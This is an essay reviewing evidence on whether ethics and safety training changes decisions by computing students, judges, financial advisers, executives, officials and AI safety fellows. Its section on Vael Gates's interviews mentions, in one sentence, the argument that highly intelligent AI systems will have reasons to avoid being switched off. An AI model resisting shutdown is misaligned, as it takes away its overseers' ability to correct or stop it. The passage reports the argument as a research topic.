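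In autumn 2021, researchers at Northeastern University in Boston registered their study plan in advance and measured students' moral attitudes as well as their opinion of the teaching. They report in *The Effectiveness of Embedded Values Analysis Modules in Computer Science Education* (2022) that the modules had a positive effect on those attitudes and left students feeling better prepared for the moral problems they expected to meet in their careers. Northeastern has no doctoral programme in philosophy, so a university can get this result without a supply of philosophy students like Harvard's.

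One of the attitude measures in the Northeastern results showed no effect. Answers to a control question, which the teaching should not affect, also changed. Some of the improvement on the other questions may therefore have come from something besides the modules, such as the rest of the term or students learning which answers their teachers wanted.

Diane Horton and colleagues at the University of Toronto used a comparison group in *Embedding Ethics in Computer Science Courses* (2022). They added two modules on contact tracing during the covid pandemic to one follow-on programming course and left a similar course unchanged. The modules required students to argue for the interests of an assigned group, such as health workers or people who put privacy first.

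All the students answered six questions about their interest in ethical issues and their confidence in dealing with them, for a maximum of 42 points. Somerset's notes on the paper give the average scores:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 217 students with modules | 28.1 | 32.4 |
| 624 students without modules | 27.9 | 28.2 |

The students who took the modules gained about four points more than the others, or roughly 0.7 of a point per question, which is a sizeable change for two classes. However, Horton and colleagues didn't assign students to the courses at random, and the groups differed. For example, 38 per cent of the untaught group were women, against 24 per cent of the taught group. But the two groups started with nearly the same scores, so such differences probably don't explain the whole gain.

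In a follow-up published in 2023, Horton and colleagues found that a first module reliably benefited students, but that students who had several in one term reported no more confidence than those who had one. Scores fell between terms, and a new module brought them back to their earlier level. They concluded that a modest number of modules, spread over a degree, may be enough to maintain the effect, according to the University of Toronto's *Publications and Presentations*.

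This fits poorly with Harvard's theory. Grosz and colleagues expected the effect of the modules to compound, but at Toronto it seemed to need repeated teaching to last. If students' confidence fades over a few months' break, it may be largely gone ten years later, when some of them run a team, unless their employers keep up the teaching. But students could get better at spotting problems without feeling more confident, or the reverse.

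In 2024, Horton and colleagues asked students about their placements in industry or research. Their results suggest that the modules can help students recognise ethical issues at work and deal with them. The university now says that research confirms the programme's impact ["beyond the classroom"](). This is a stronger claim than the study made. Horton and colleagues relied on students' own reports of whether the modules had helped, and they called for more research.

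### Whether a code of ethics changes decisions

Asking people what they would do in a particular situation is a harder test than asking how they feel about ethics. In *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018) gave this harder test to 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers. The ACM, the main international association for computing, intends its code to guide members' decisions.

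Each participant imagined joining a company as lead developer. The researchers told about half of them, chosen at random, that the company's culture was based on strong ethical standards. They told the others that it was based on the ACM code, and showed them a short version with a link to the full text. All then decided what they would do in 11 situations. In one, they chose between downloading confidential data to a personal drive to work on at home and staying late at the office.

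The code made no statistically significant difference to any of the 11 decisions, for either students or professionals. Leaving out the few students who had barely looked at the background material didn't change this.

One situation resembled the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which the company's software detected when inspectors were testing a car and cut its pollution only then. Among the professionals, 21 of the 49 who had seen the code of ethics were willing to write software that evades a test, compared with 21 of the 56 who had not. Students were less willing, but the code made little difference to them either (5 of the 29 who had seen it were willing, compared with 7 of the 34 who had not).

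The experiment has two weaknesses as evidence that codes are useless. With about 50 professionals in each group, McNamara and colleagues could easily have missed a difference of 20 percentage points, which would matter a great deal across a whole profession. The comparison group also read that their company cared about ethics, so the experiment tested whether a detailed code adds anything to a general reminder. It provides little evidence on whether either is better than not mentioning ethics. In other fields, several studies have found that people make fewer unethical choices when they have a code, while others have found no effect.

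Reading a code of ethics for a few minutes is also a much weaker intervention than taking a course. In the university's report on the experiment (NC State, 2018), Murphy-Hill called maintaining a good code admirable but asked what else the profession could do to promote ethical behaviour.

Nineteen of the students mentioned the Volkswagen scandal when the researchers asked whether they had recognised any news stories, and none of those 19 would write the cheating software. The other students were more willing to do so, and the difference is statistically significant. McNamara and colleagues suggest that connecting decisions to well-known disasters may work better than principles. But the researchers didn't randomly assign who knew about Volkswagen. Students who follow such news may have cared more about honesty to begin with, which could explain the difference.

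### Where graduates look for work

For most computing students, the first serious moral decision of their career is whom to work for. *Cost-of-Ethics Crisis* (Abdalla, Abdalla and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 129 students and recent graduates in Canada and the United States about their job searches. All came from institutions that taught AI ethics in some form.

The participants ranked what mattered to them in a job, with 1 as the most important. Pay came first, with an average rank of 2.31, followed by professional development (3.26), work-life balance (3.38), location (3.47) and workplace culture (4.09). Ethical concerns came last of the six listed considerations, at 5.01.

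Abdalla and colleagues then asked about five possible objections to an employer, such as military contracts or invasion of privacy. Sixty-five per cent of the participants had applied to at least one of Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Meta and Microsoft. If a participant had objected to a practice and applied to a company linked to it, the researchers gave examples of what the company had done and asked whether the participant had known about them.

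The table covers the 90 participants who were in their fourth year or had recently graduated. One person can appear in several rows.

| Objection | Applied to a company linked to it | Of these, already knew at least some of the examples |
|---|---|---|
| Military use of their work | 12 | 6 |
| Exploitative working conditions | 17 | 12 |
| Harm to the environment | 14 | 6 |
| Invasion of privacy | 17 | 11 |
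| Harm to mental health | 12 | 10 |

In 45 of these 72 cases, the applicant already knew something about the conduct. More information would have come too late for them. Of all the participants with such a conflict, only 55 per cent said the examples made them less likely to apply.

However, not everyone in the table was inconsistent. The survey offered three levels of concern, and people who chose either of the lower two said they would avoid certain teams but still apply to other parts of the company. Only those with a "strong concern" ruled out the whole company. Just seven of the 90 chose this answer about the environment, so at least seven of the 14 people in that row had not contradicted their answers.

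Among participants who said the examples would not change their decision to apply, about a fifth said salary and prestige outweighed their concerns. Similar shares said that every large company does such things, or that their decision would depend on their own role. Canadians often wrote that they were desperate for any job, while Americans were more likely to mention pay and career progress. Some thought the responsibility lay with managers or legislators.

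Students also commonly argued that if they didn't take the job, the company would hire someone else, which is the third premise applied to a single employee. This is often true of a junior post with hundreds of applicants, where a refusal may delay the company by only a few days, but it is much less true of a senior researcher with rare skills. Students who learn to make this excuse may keep making it later in their careers, when it is no longer accurate.

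Many participants thought they were more alone in their concerns than they were. Twenty-two per cent were strongly concerned about privacy, but only 1 per cent thought most graduates in their field were. For mental health, the figures were 23 and 6 per cent. This could matter for collective action, because an engineer who expects no support from colleagues has less reason to object, as in the assurance game. Telling students what their classmates think might help. But people who care about ethics are more likely to answer such a survey, so other graduates may be less concerned than the participants.

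Because of that bias, the average graduate may rank ethics even lower than this sample did. Abdalla and colleagues recruited through university departments, professors and online student forums, and they say the sample is too small to represent computing students in general. A ranking also doesn't show how people use ethics in a decision. For example, someone might rule out employers they consider unethical, then choose among the rest mainly by pay.

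The survey shows that many students taught ethics in the present way are still willing to apply to companies whose conduct troubles them. It had no comparison group of students who weren't taught ethics, so we can't tell from it whether the teaching failed. Without the teaching, students might have ranked ethics even lower, or applied to even more of the companies they objected to.

In the job survey, 48 per cent of the older participants were not concerned about military use of their work, while only 22 per cent were unconcerned about privacy. Abdalla and colleagues think ethics syllabuses could partly explain the difference. A 2020 review by Casey Fiesler and colleagues found that none of the technology ethics syllabuses they examined dealt with military uses, while just over half dealt with privacy. Patriotism could also explain the difference, since some of the American participants wrote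 that military work would be an honour.

Abdalla and colleagues also read the syllabuses of the six institutions with the most participants. Only one explicitly treated students as future workers with moral responsibilities. The others discussed professional standards, regulation or past scandals, which are useful topics but don't prepare a student to decide whether to take a job at a company she disapproves of.

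### Concern for the public over a whole degree

An ethics module takes a few hours of a degree that lasts about four years, and the rest of the degree may teach students something different. Erin Cech, an American sociologist, examined this in *Culture of Disengagement in Engineering Education?* (2014). She followed more than 300 engineering students at four American colleges and asked them repeatedly how much they valued their professional and ethical responsibilities, understanding the consequences of technology, understanding how people use machines, and social consciousness.

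In Cech's study, engineering students' concern for public welfare fell significantly during their degrees. Students cared more about it where they thought their programme's culture emphasised it. Cech argued that engineering education treats social questions as separate from "real" engineering, so students learn to leave them to others.

Her study lasted far longer than the evaluations of ethics modules, but it has a similar gap because she compared engineering students with their own earlier answers and not with students of other subjects. Some of the decline could come from students getting older and closer to the job market. They had also started their degrees in the early 2000s, well before embedded modules became popular.

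Later research is more mixed. Angela Bielefeldt and Nathan Canney (2016) surveyed engineering students at five institutions between September 2012 and March 2014. The students' sense of social responsibility showed no significant change in 57 per cent of cases, fell in 23 per cent and rose in 20 per cent. That is close to no change on average, though eighteen months is shorter than a degree. The students whose scores fell had started with unusually high ones, and people with an extreme score on one survey tend to score nearer the average on the next, even if their views stay the same.

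Work experience can also undo some of what courses achieve. Engineering students interviewed by Greg Rulifson and Angela Bielefeldt said that ethics courses could broaden their sense of responsibility. Some technical courses and internships narrowed it again, and a few students came to put more weight on loyalty to their company. If this is common in AI, it would be a serious problem, because students who want to work for a frontier developer usually do internships first.

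Ethics modules may help even if students' concern doesn't rise during the degree, because it might have fallen without them. Finding out would require comparing these students with similar students who had no ethics modules.

### What a better study would have to do

The research so far moderately supports the claim that ethics teaching changes what computing students say they believe, at least for a few months. It gives almost no support to the claim that those beliefs change their decisions. None of these studies examined a product, so none could show an effect on what companies build.

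Even a graduate who acts on her beliefs may have no effect on the product. In interviews by David Widder and colleagues (2023), software engineers often worried about how customers would use their work but had little influence over that use. An engineer may raise a concern and lose the argument, or resign and leave the work to a colleague.

A convincing study would start by assigning ethics teaching at random. For example, a group of universities that wants to introduce ethics modules but can't staff every course at once could draw lots to decide which classes get them first. With enough classes, the two groups of students would be alike apart from the teaching.

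The researchers would next have to observe how the graduates behave at work. A few years after graduation, they could hire people from both groups for a short programming job that contains a problem nobody mentions, such as a file of medical records that the client has no right to use. They would record who raises the problem. The graduates would have agreed years earlier to occasional tests of their work, without knowing when the tests would happen or what they would involve.

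Such a study would have to be large. If 10 per cent of the untaught graduates and 15 per cent of the taught ones raise the problem, the researchers need about 700 people in each group for a good chance of detecting the difference. If the teaching raises the figure only to 12 per cent, they need about 3,800 in each group, and even more because students in the same class influence one another. A programme as large as Toronto's could supply that many students within a few years, but Toronto has already planned to give a typical computing undergraduate at least one module a year, which leaves few untaught students for comparison.

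The researchers would have to work inside companies to find out whether better decisions lead to better products. They could again choose at random which teams to train, then have outside testers who don't know which teams were trained count the serious faults in what each team releases. They would also need to record whether the trained teams released their products later, lost customers to rivals or had their decisions overruled, because these are the ways competition would cancel the effect of the teaching.

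Companies might refuse, and the results would arrive years after today's students had started work. They would also describe average engineers, but a few dozen executives and senior researchers make many of the most important decisions about frontier AI. Conduct is easier to measure in professions where each decision is recorded, as judges' sentences are.

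## Training that changed decisions: judges, financial advisers and managers

The best evidence that teaching changes what professionals do comes from outside AI. Researchers have studied American judges, financial advisers, chief executives and Pakistani civil servants, whose decisions leave records that can be counted. Most of these studies test whether training changes people's decisions at work. The study of chief executives also helps to test whether those changes last under competition.

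### Two weeks of economics for judges

In 1976 the legal scholar Henry Manne started a two-week economics course for American federal judges. The organisers paid for a beachside hotel and invited the judges' families, but the Supreme Court justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg wrote that "the instruction was far more intense than the Florida sun". Almost half of all federal judges had attended by the time the course ended in the late 1990s.

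The lecturers, who included Milton Friedman and Paul Samuelson, taught judges to compare the costs and benefits of legal rules. Suppose a factory could have prevented an accident by building a $10,000 fence. If the accident had a 1 per cent chance of happening and would have done $500,000 of damage, the expected loss was $5,000, so on this view the factory wasn't careless to go without the fence. The same reasoning can favour harsh sentences for crimes that the police seldom solve, because a rational criminal multiplies the penalty by the chance of getting caught.

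Ash, Chen and Naidu (2024), in *Ideas Have Consequences*, matched the attendance lists with about 200,000 appeal decisions and a million criminal sentences. They compared each judge's decisions before and after the course, which removes any lasting difference between judges. Simply comparing attendees with non-attendees would be misleading, because judges who already liked free markets may have been keener to attend. They then compared this change with the decisions of colleagues on the same court who took the course in other years. Courts assign most cases to judges at random, so the judges in each comparison had a similar mix of cases.

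A judge might still have signed up because his views were already changing, but the admission rules reduce this problem. The organisers admitted judges in order of application, and from 1977 until the late 1980s they had more applicants than places, so later applicants had to wait for another session. The year a judge attended therefore depended partly on his place in the queue.

The table gives the main changes after the course. A standard deviation is a measure of how much decisions or opinions typically vary.

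| Outcome | Change after the course |
|---|---|
| Economic language in appeal opinions | Up about 0.3 standard deviations |
| Votes against labour and environmental agencies | Up 16 to 17 percentage points |
| Offenders sent to prison, all crimes | Up 6 percentage points |
| Offenders sent to prison, drug crimes | Up 4 points, not statistically significant |
| Offenders sent to prison, other crimes | Up 8 percentage points |
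| Length of sentence | Up about 20% |

A judge who would have ruled against the agencies in 40 of 100 appeals would do so in 56 or 57 after the course. In a smaller set of hand-coded appeals, judges also voted more conservatively on economic questions, but their votes on other subjects barely changed.

The course hardly covered criminal law, so judges seem to have applied its general way of thinking to criminal cases. The weaker effect on drug crimes also fits the course's content, since Friedman argued in his lectures for legalising recreational drugs.

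The result on agencies is less certain than its size suggests. In most versions of the analysis, judges had begun to turn against the agencies in the three years before they attended. This early movement disappears when Ash and colleagues allow for each judge's own trend, but they can't rule out that some judges signed up because their views were already shifting. The effect on agency votes also disappears when the analysis gives more weight to courts and years with more cases. The effect on prison sentences remains under that weighting, though it too could partly reflect earlier trends.

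Ash and colleagues could reliably estimate the effect only for the first few years, because the judges in the comparison group soon took the course too. The additional economic language faded in the long run. The organisers also sent former students material and invited them to further events, and some judges took advanced courses, so the effect may not come from the two-week course alone.

Federal judges have unusually wide discretion. They serve for life, and the Supreme Court reviews fewer than one in a hundred appeals court decisions. A judge who rules cautiously doesn't lose cases to a bolder judge, so judges face almost none of the competitive pressure that AI companies do.

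Some judges compete for promotion, but the course seems to have helped them. Trial judges who attended were more likely to reach a higher court, at least under Republican presidents. The study therefore shows that experienced professionals can change important decisions after a short course when the change does them little harm, but not whether the judges would have changed their decisions if doing so had hurt their careers.

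### An exam with less ethics in it

Financial advisers face more temptation. About one in 12 American advisers and financial representatives has misconduct on record, ranging from failing to explain a risk to forging a client's signature (Sutherland, 2020, *Study finds ethics can be taught*).

Financial representatives must pass certain exams, such as the Series 66, to sell investment advice. In 2010, the examiners responded to calls for more technical training by cutting the share of the Series 66 on rules and ethics from 80 per cent to 50 per cent and giving the rest to subjects such as market theory. The change let researchers see what happened when a profession studied less ethics.

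Kowaleski, Sutherland and Vetter (2020), in *Can ethics be taught?*, compared advisers who worked for the same employer in the same place and year but had passed different versions of the exam. Those who had passed the older version, which covered more rules and ethics, were a quarter less likely to commit misconduct. If 4 in 1,000 advisers who passed the newer version committed misconduct in a given year, about 3 in 1,000 who passed the older one would.

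Selection effects are less of a problem here than with voluntary courses, because everyone had to pass the exam and the date determined which version they took. Still, a candidate who was bad at mathematics might have hurried to sit the old exam, or the new one might have attracted people with different strengths. Kowaleski and colleagues concluded that such differences did not fully explain the result.

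According to Walsh in *Can ethics be taught?*, the difference also appears for fraud and theft, which nobody needs an exam to recognise as wrong. The older exam therefore seems to have influenced what advisers considered acceptable, rather than just telling them which rules existed. But preparing for it may instead have made them more aware of the punishment, which would produce the same pattern without changing their values.

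The least experienced advisers responded most. People who had committed misconduct in an earlier job responded little or not at all, and the exam made less difference in firms where misconduct was common (MIT Sloan, *Can ethics be taught?*, 2019). A course may therefore have the least effect on the people and companies that most need it.

The advisers had discretion over their own conduct, such as whether to forge a signature. They also faced some competition, because a dishonest colleague might sell more. But binding rules supported the training. Regulators punish forgery, so rivals who cheated took a risk.

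Recorded misconduct is also only one measure of an adviser's work. Sutherland notes that more technical training may have improved advisers' recommendations, which the study did not measure. Clients might therefore have gained something from the new exam even though they lost some protection from dishonest advisers.

### Whether leaving reforms a company

Advisers who had passed the older exam were also more likely to leave employers with scandals. In 2016 the public learned that staff at the bank Wells Fargo had opened millions of accounts without customers' permission to meet sales targets. Many advisers left, and those who had passed the older exam were the most likely to go.

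Advisers who took the older exam were also 6.5 per cent more likely to leave firms before a major scandal became public, Walsh reports. The difference is small, about 106 or 107 departures for every 100 in an equally large group who took the new exam.

Leaving may protect an adviser's conscience and reputation without making the industry more honest. Suppose 50 of a firm's advisers took the old exam and 50 took the new one, and each year 3 per cent of the first group and 4 per cent of the second commit misconduct. If 20 of the first group leave and people who took the new exam replace them, the firm's average rises from 3.5 to 3.7 per cent. The firms that hire the leavers improve by a similar amount, so clients as a whole are no safer.

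The total amount of misconduct can change if colleagues influence one another. Stephen Dimmock and colleagues (2018) studied mergers of advisory firms and found that advisers became 37 per cent more likely to commit misconduct if their new colleagues had a record of it. When honest people leave a bad firm, behaviour may therefore get worse there and improve at the firm they join. Nobody has shown which effect is larger.

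Someone who leaves a company is more likely to reform it if she is hard to replace. Threatening to leave can then be more effective than leaving, because the company can still keep her by changing course.

Outsiders can also learn from departures. Sutherland writes that when more advisers who took the older exam leave a firm in one year, a scandal is more likely there the next year. Employees probably notice warning signs first, such as aggressive sales targets or managers who ignore complaints. A regulator who tracked departures could inspect such firms early, and the resignations would contribute to reform even if the company learned nothing from them.

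### Chief executives with business degrees

In *Eclipse of Rent-Sharing*, Acemoglu, He and le Maire (2025) studied what happened to workers when a chief executive with a business degree replaced one without. They followed 1,300 American and 2,366 Danish companies that made this change for the first time, and compared them with companies that never had a business-educated chief executive.

Within five years, workers' pay was about 6 per cent lower in the United States and 3 per cent lower in Denmark than it would otherwise have been. An American worker who would have earned $50,000 instead earned about $47,000. Most companies gave smaller pay rises rather than cutting anyone's pay in cash terms. Output, investment, employment and productivity did not improve.

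But shareholders did better. Return on assets (profit as a share of what a company owns) rose by about 1.5 percentage points in both countries, and American stock returns also rose. The new chief executives made the companies more profitable mainly by giving workers a smaller share of what they produced.

There are two selection problems, because companies choose their chief executives and people choose their degrees. A company in trouble might appoint a business graduate because it already plans to restrain pay, but Acemoglu and colleagues found no unusual trend in pay before the appointments. They also found similar results when the previous chief executive had retired or, in Denmark, died. A company is less likely to have timed these changes to suit its wage policy.

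In the United States, they also used the make-up of the board to test whether appointing a business graduate lowered pay. Boards with more business graduates among their outside directors were much more likely to choose a business graduate when a chief executive retired. Companies with such boards did not have different pay trends before the retirement, which makes it less likely that the directors themselves were holding down wages. When the make-up of the board led to the appointment of a business graduate, pay fell in much the same way.

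These methods deal with the company's choice, but people who care less about sharing profits might be more attracted to business school. In an earlier version of the paper, Acemoglu and colleagues tried to separate the effect of the degree from the type of person who takes it, using the influence of role models on Danish students' choice of subject. They concluded that the education itself mattered. The 2025 version leaves this question to a companion paper, so it has stronger evidence that chief executives differ in how they pay than that business schools cause the difference.

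Some details suggest that the teaching had an effect. From the 1970s, business schools increasingly taught that managers should maximise value for shareholders and cut unnecessary costs. Pay per worker fell by 3.6 per cent under Danish chief executives who had graduated after 1980, compared with 1.1 per cent under earlier graduates. Danish managers with economics degrees had no similar effect. However, business schools may also have attracted a different kind of student after 1980.

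### How much competition left to the manager

Competition evidently left companies room to choose how to divide the money. After the change of chief executive, they did not gain market share, and they were no more or less likely to close. If competition had fixed wages, the previous chief executive could not have paid more without losing business, and the new one could not have lowered wages without losing workers the company needed.

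Acemoglu and colleagues also tested this by looking at what companies did with higher export earnings. For example, German demand for a certain pump might suddenly rise, so that Danish companies exporting it earn more. When such gains raised profit per worker by 10 per cent, chief executives without business degrees raised hourly wages by about 1.1 per cent, while those with business degrees did not raise them at all. The two groups increased sales and investment by similar amounts, so the business graduates weren't using the money to grow faster.

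Five years after the change, American companies spent about 1.7 percentage points less of their sales on pay. This gives a rough idea of how much money the chief executive could choose how to use. For an AI company with $50 billion in yearly sales, the same share would be $850 million a year, enough to fund a great deal of safety research. But companies may give up money more readily than speed, and an AI company that spends generously on safety could still refuse to delay a model.

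Competition did limit the choice to some extent. The effect on wages was larger in industries dominated by a few companies, which usually have more profit to share. A company with thin profits and many close competitors would have found it harder to pay generously. The companies that appointed business graduates also tended to pay more than similar companies before the appointment, so some were moving towards what their rivals already paid.

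Investors may also limit managers' discretion even when customers don't. The share of employees at large American companies who worked under a business-educated chief executive rose from about 35 per cent in the 1980s to 55 per cent in the 2010s. After one company appointed a business graduate, similar companies in the same industry and region became more likely to do so. Boards may have noticed the higher profits or just followed fashion. Either way, a generous chief executive could run a successful company for years and still be succeeded by someone with the opposite view.

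The wage study matters for the fourth premise. It is good evidence against the idea that competition dictates every important decision, because companies in similar positions treated workers differently and survived. But the training moved managers toward decisions that shareholders liked. Those shareholders might be much less patient with a chief executive who learned to delay profitable products for the public's sake.

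### Training assigned by lottery

In *Training Policymakers in Econometrics*, Mehmood, Naseer and Chen (2021) randomly assigned econometrics training to deputy ministers in Pakistan, who are civil servants, not elected politicians. Econometrics uses statistics to find out, among other things, whether a policy caused a result or merely came before it.

Officials first chose whether they wanted a high or a low chance of receiving a popular econometrics book. A lottery then gave each of them either that book or a self-help book. Because officials who were equally keen on econometrics could receive different books, the researchers could separate the effect of the training from the wish to have it. Both groups then attended a workshop where they watched lectures by their book's authors, summarised the chapters and applied the ideas to their work. The self-help group therefore had a similar amount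 of teaching and attention, but on another subject.

*Training Policymakers in Econometrics* (Mehmood, 2022) reports that officials who studied econometrics scored 0.5 to 0.8 standard deviations higher in national exams on research methods and public policy. They also said they valued quantitative evidence more, and their commissioning of randomised trials rose to four times the comparison level. This is a change in behaviour as well as opinion, but the number of trials may still be small if officials had commissioned hardly any before.

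An official who learns to interpret experimental trials may approve a useful technology sooner or block a harmful one, depending on the results, so the training won't necessarily make officials more cautious. For AI, it would help most where good evidence exists, but much of the disagreement about catastrophic risk is about events that nobody can safely test in a trial.

*Altruism in governance* (Mehmood, Naseer and Chen, 2024) describes another experiment with Pakistani officials, which came closer to teaching ethics. The researchers randomly assigned junior deputy ministers to different ways of teaching altruism. Those who learned that empathy is useful became at least 0.4 standard deviations more altruistic. The paper reports that they also visited orphanages and volunteered in poor schools more often.

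These officials' blood donations doubled, but only when the blood bank asked for their exact blood type. Mehmood and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the training helped officials see things from another person's position. Another possible explanation is that officials who read a general appeal may expect somebody else to respond, but have less reason to expect that when the blood bank needs their type. If so, ethics training for AI staff might work better when it shows them which decisions depend on them.

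Giving blood takes about an hour and gives no rival an advantage. The experiment shows that training can increase some kinds of generosity, but it doesn't show that training would persuade a minister to accept a slower economy or a weaker army.

In a randomised experiment, Jonas Hjort and colleagues (2021) told some Brazilian mayors about research showing that reminder letters lead more people to pay their taxes. Those mayors' towns became 10 percentage points more likely to send such letters. The mayors had an obvious reason to use the information, because the letters are cheap and bring in money. Acting on a briefing about AI risk would usually be more expensive, and officials might never see the benefit.

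### What carries over to AI

The effects of training varied a good deal within each group, which helps show where it might work in AI.

| Who had the training | Where the effect was largest | Where there was little or no effect |
|---|---|---|
| Judges | Economic language before 1987, when the ideas were newer | Appeals unrelated to economics |
| Financial advisers | People with little experience | People with earlier misconduct |
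| Chief executives | Industries with little competition | Danish companies hit by falling exports, where both kinds of manager kept wages steady |
| Pakistani officials who learned empathy | Requests for their exact blood type | Other requests for blood |

The conclusions apply best to officials who write AI rules or decide how to enforce them. Like judges, they make decisions that companies must follow. If one course changes how an agency tests every frontier model, it could matter more than teaching the same course to hundreds of engineers. However, ministers and legislators don't have life tenure, and they may fear losing an election or falling behind another country.

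Experience need not prevent officials or executives from learning. Most federal judges are well into their careers, but many changed their decisions after training in economics. The subject was new to many of them, whereas experienced financial advisers had already formed habits in the work their exam covered. A minister who has never thought about loss of control over AI may therefore respond more to training than the head of an AI company, who has probably heard the main arguments many times.

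AI executives have some discretion, as their companies' delays in 2026 showed, but none of the training in these studies taught people to accept a large loss that their competitors could avoid. The financial advisers' training came closest, though the law also supported them.

Company culture could also limit the effect of training. If misconduct spreads between colleagues at an AI company as it does in advisory firms, a new employee who has learned to report safety problems may stop after seeing managers ignore them. Training a whole team, including its manager, might work better than training one person, though none of these studies compared the two.

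Training can also make people less willing to restrain themselves or others. Business foundations and corporations paid for much of the judges' course, and after taking it, judges ruled more often against the agencies that regulate business. Manne told potential donors that the course was relevant to competition law, and ten of the eleven large companies he wrote to sent him $10,000 within a few weeks. The course probably persuaded judges partly because respected economists taught a general method rather than simply telling them how to rule.

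A course for legislators on the economics of AI could work in the same way. Even accurate lessons on the cost of regulation and China's progress could make them less willing to pass safety rules, especially if the course said little about accidents. Ash and colleagues cite an experiment by John Ifcher and Homa Zarghamee (2018) in which even brief teaching based on standard economic assumptions made people more self-interested in games where everyone gains from cooperation. AI developers who learn to expect selfishness from their rivals may be less willing to be the first to take precautions.

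## Safety training for AI researchers, and what trained staff have changed

Judges can act on what they learn in a course without falling behind a competitor, but people who study AI risk usually hope to influence companies that do have competitors. What they have achieved therefore tests the last step in the education argument, that changed decisions lead to changed outcomes.

### Courses, fellowships and briefings

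In 2021 a few people in Cambridge who wanted to work on AI safety but couldn't find a course started reading groups. These grew into BlueDot Impact, a non-profit whose online courses take 25 to 40 hours and cover subjects such as how to control AI models and what governments can do about them. It now has more than 10,000 alumni.

MATS, a research fellowship, takes far fewer people and trains them for longer. Its fellows spend 12 weeks on a project, mostly in Berkeley or London, with a mentor who may work for Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI. They receive $6,400 a month, plus housing and meals. About 2,200 people applied for the summer 2026 programme, and MATS made about 120 offers.

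Other programmes train people for government. The Horizon Fellowship places specialists in AI and biotechnology in American federal agencies, congressional offices and think tanks for up to two years, according to Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026). In a job advertisement, *Senior Program Associate, Accelerator Fellowship*, Horizon reports more than 80 placements since 2022 and another 35 fellows in 2026. TechCongress' *Where They're Serving* lists 15 technologists who joined congressional offices in 2026, though AI is only one of their subjects.

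ControlAI, a campaign group, teaches politicians in meetings. By March 2026 it had briefed 279 lawmakers and more than 90 congressional offices in the United States, according to *ControlAI's 2025 Impact Report* (Andrea Miotti, 2026).

### Where graduates work, and why

Most of the published figures come from the organisations that run the training. An exception is Clay's *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, which examines the online profiles of 647 past participants in nine fellowships, including MATS.

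| Training | Latest figure | Who produced it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| BlueDot's courses | 25% of graduates find "impactful roles" within six months | BlueDot Impact | No definition of an impactful role |
| MATS | 75% of those who graduated before 2026 work in AI safety or security | MATS | No comparison with rejected applicants |
| Nine fellowships | About 80% of alumni work in AI safety | Clay | A quick personal judgement of who counts |
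| Horizon Fellowship | "A large majority" stay in policy or public service | Horizon | No percentage |

These figures describe where graduates work, and selection effects could explain much of them.

When BlueDot's 2022 course on AI alignment began, 18 of its 342 participants were working on AI safety. Two years later, the organisers found 123 who were, mostly full time. But 85 of the 105 newcomers had said in their applications that they wanted such a career. The organisers judged that most of the other 20 would not have entered the field without the course. On that judgement, the course changed the careers of slightly under 6 per cent of its participants, whereas a simple before-and-after comparison would suggest 31 per cent.

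Even 6 per cent may be good value, since the course cost £440 a student, or roughly £7,500 for each of the 20. The organisers also believe they helped many of the other 85 find good jobs sooner, which matters if only a few years are left to make AI safe.

In *Do AI safety talent programmes work?* (2026), Thomas-Walters, an evaluation specialist with no stake in the programmes, audited 17 of them and found that none had published a comparison with similar people who didn't take part. Thomas-Walters thinks that some programmes' results may reflect whom they select. For example, 30 per cent of MATS alumni in one survey said they would have taken part without any stipend, and people that keen might well have entered the field anyway. MATS itself warns that its 2025 alumni survey attracted mainly engaged and successful alumni, and treats the answers as an upper limit on its impact.

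Ryan Kidd of MATS responded to the audit by saying that the programme mainly tries to get talented people into safety work faster. In an earlier survey, 24 per cent of alumni said MATS had brought a publication forward by at least a month. Marius Hobbhahn says Apollo Research, the safety organisation he founded, would not exist without MATS. These are participants' own estimates, but a founder probably knows better than most what made his organisation possible.

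A placement also adds little if the employer would otherwise have hired somebody just as good. Weronika Żurek, whose review of the field Thomas-Walters cites, estimates that 2,000 to 2,500 people will finish research fellowships in 2026. She thinks the field has a greater shortage of senior mentors and experienced managers than of junior researchers. If she is right, new graduates who get junior posts may mostly be taking them from other graduates.

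Thomas-Walters proposes comparing applicants who were barely accepted with those who barely missed out. Application scores predict performance so poorly that the two groups should be much alike. Researchers could look up both groups' jobs 18 months later without changing how programmes select fellows, though they would have to pool several programmes to get enough people. They would learn less about the strongest fellows, who scored well above the cutoff and may include most of the future founders.

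### What a conversation can change

In early 2022 Vael Gates, a postdoctoral fellow at Stanford, interviewed 97 AI researchers, nearly all of whom had submitted papers to one of two leading conferences. Gates asked what they thought of the arguments that highly intelligent systems will fail to do exactly what their designers intend, and that such systems will have reasons to avoid being switched off.

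Gates contacted 86 interviewees again five or six months later, and 82 replied. Fifty-one per cent reported a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 15 per cent, about a dozen people, said the interview had led them to do something new at work. *Predicting research interest in AI alignment* reports that none of that dozen had expressed interest in alignment research during the interview. They may have made smaller changes within their existing work.

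This is some of the most direct evidence that information about AI risk affects what AI researchers do, but it is weak. The researchers reported their own actions, and Gates had no comparison group. Gates also recalls that usually fewer than 5 per cent of the researchers invited accepted, and that those who did tended to be sociable people with time to spare. But the invitation didn't mention AI safety, so they didn't accept out of existing concern about it.

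Many interviewees assumed that governments, companies or society in general would deal with the danger. The Pakistani officials may similarly have left others to answer general appeals for blood.

ControlAI's briefings reach people who can write binding rules. By 5 May 2026, after more than 160 meetings, 125 British parliamentarians had signed its statement on the risk from superintelligence, including 32 from the devolved legislatures (*How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?*). That is a lot of signatures for a small group that relied mostly on cold approaches. But politicians who agree to a meeting are probably more receptive than those who ignore the email, and signing a statement requires little of them.

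ControlAI's *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* (2026) reports that more parliamentarians now speak openly in favour of a prohibition. The group also drafted a bill against developing superintelligence, and the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced it. Bills from individual members very rarely become law, according to Out-Law's *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*. The briefings have changed what some legislators say in public but haven't yet produced a rule that binds developers.

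### Founding a company

Founders have more discretion than almost anyone else in the industry, and worry about AI risk helped create two of its leading companies. In 2014 Nick Bostrom argued in his book *Superintelligence* that a machine far more intelligent than people could wipe them out. Elon Musk recommended the book that summer. Sam Altman praised it early in 2015, when he wrote that such machines were probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival.

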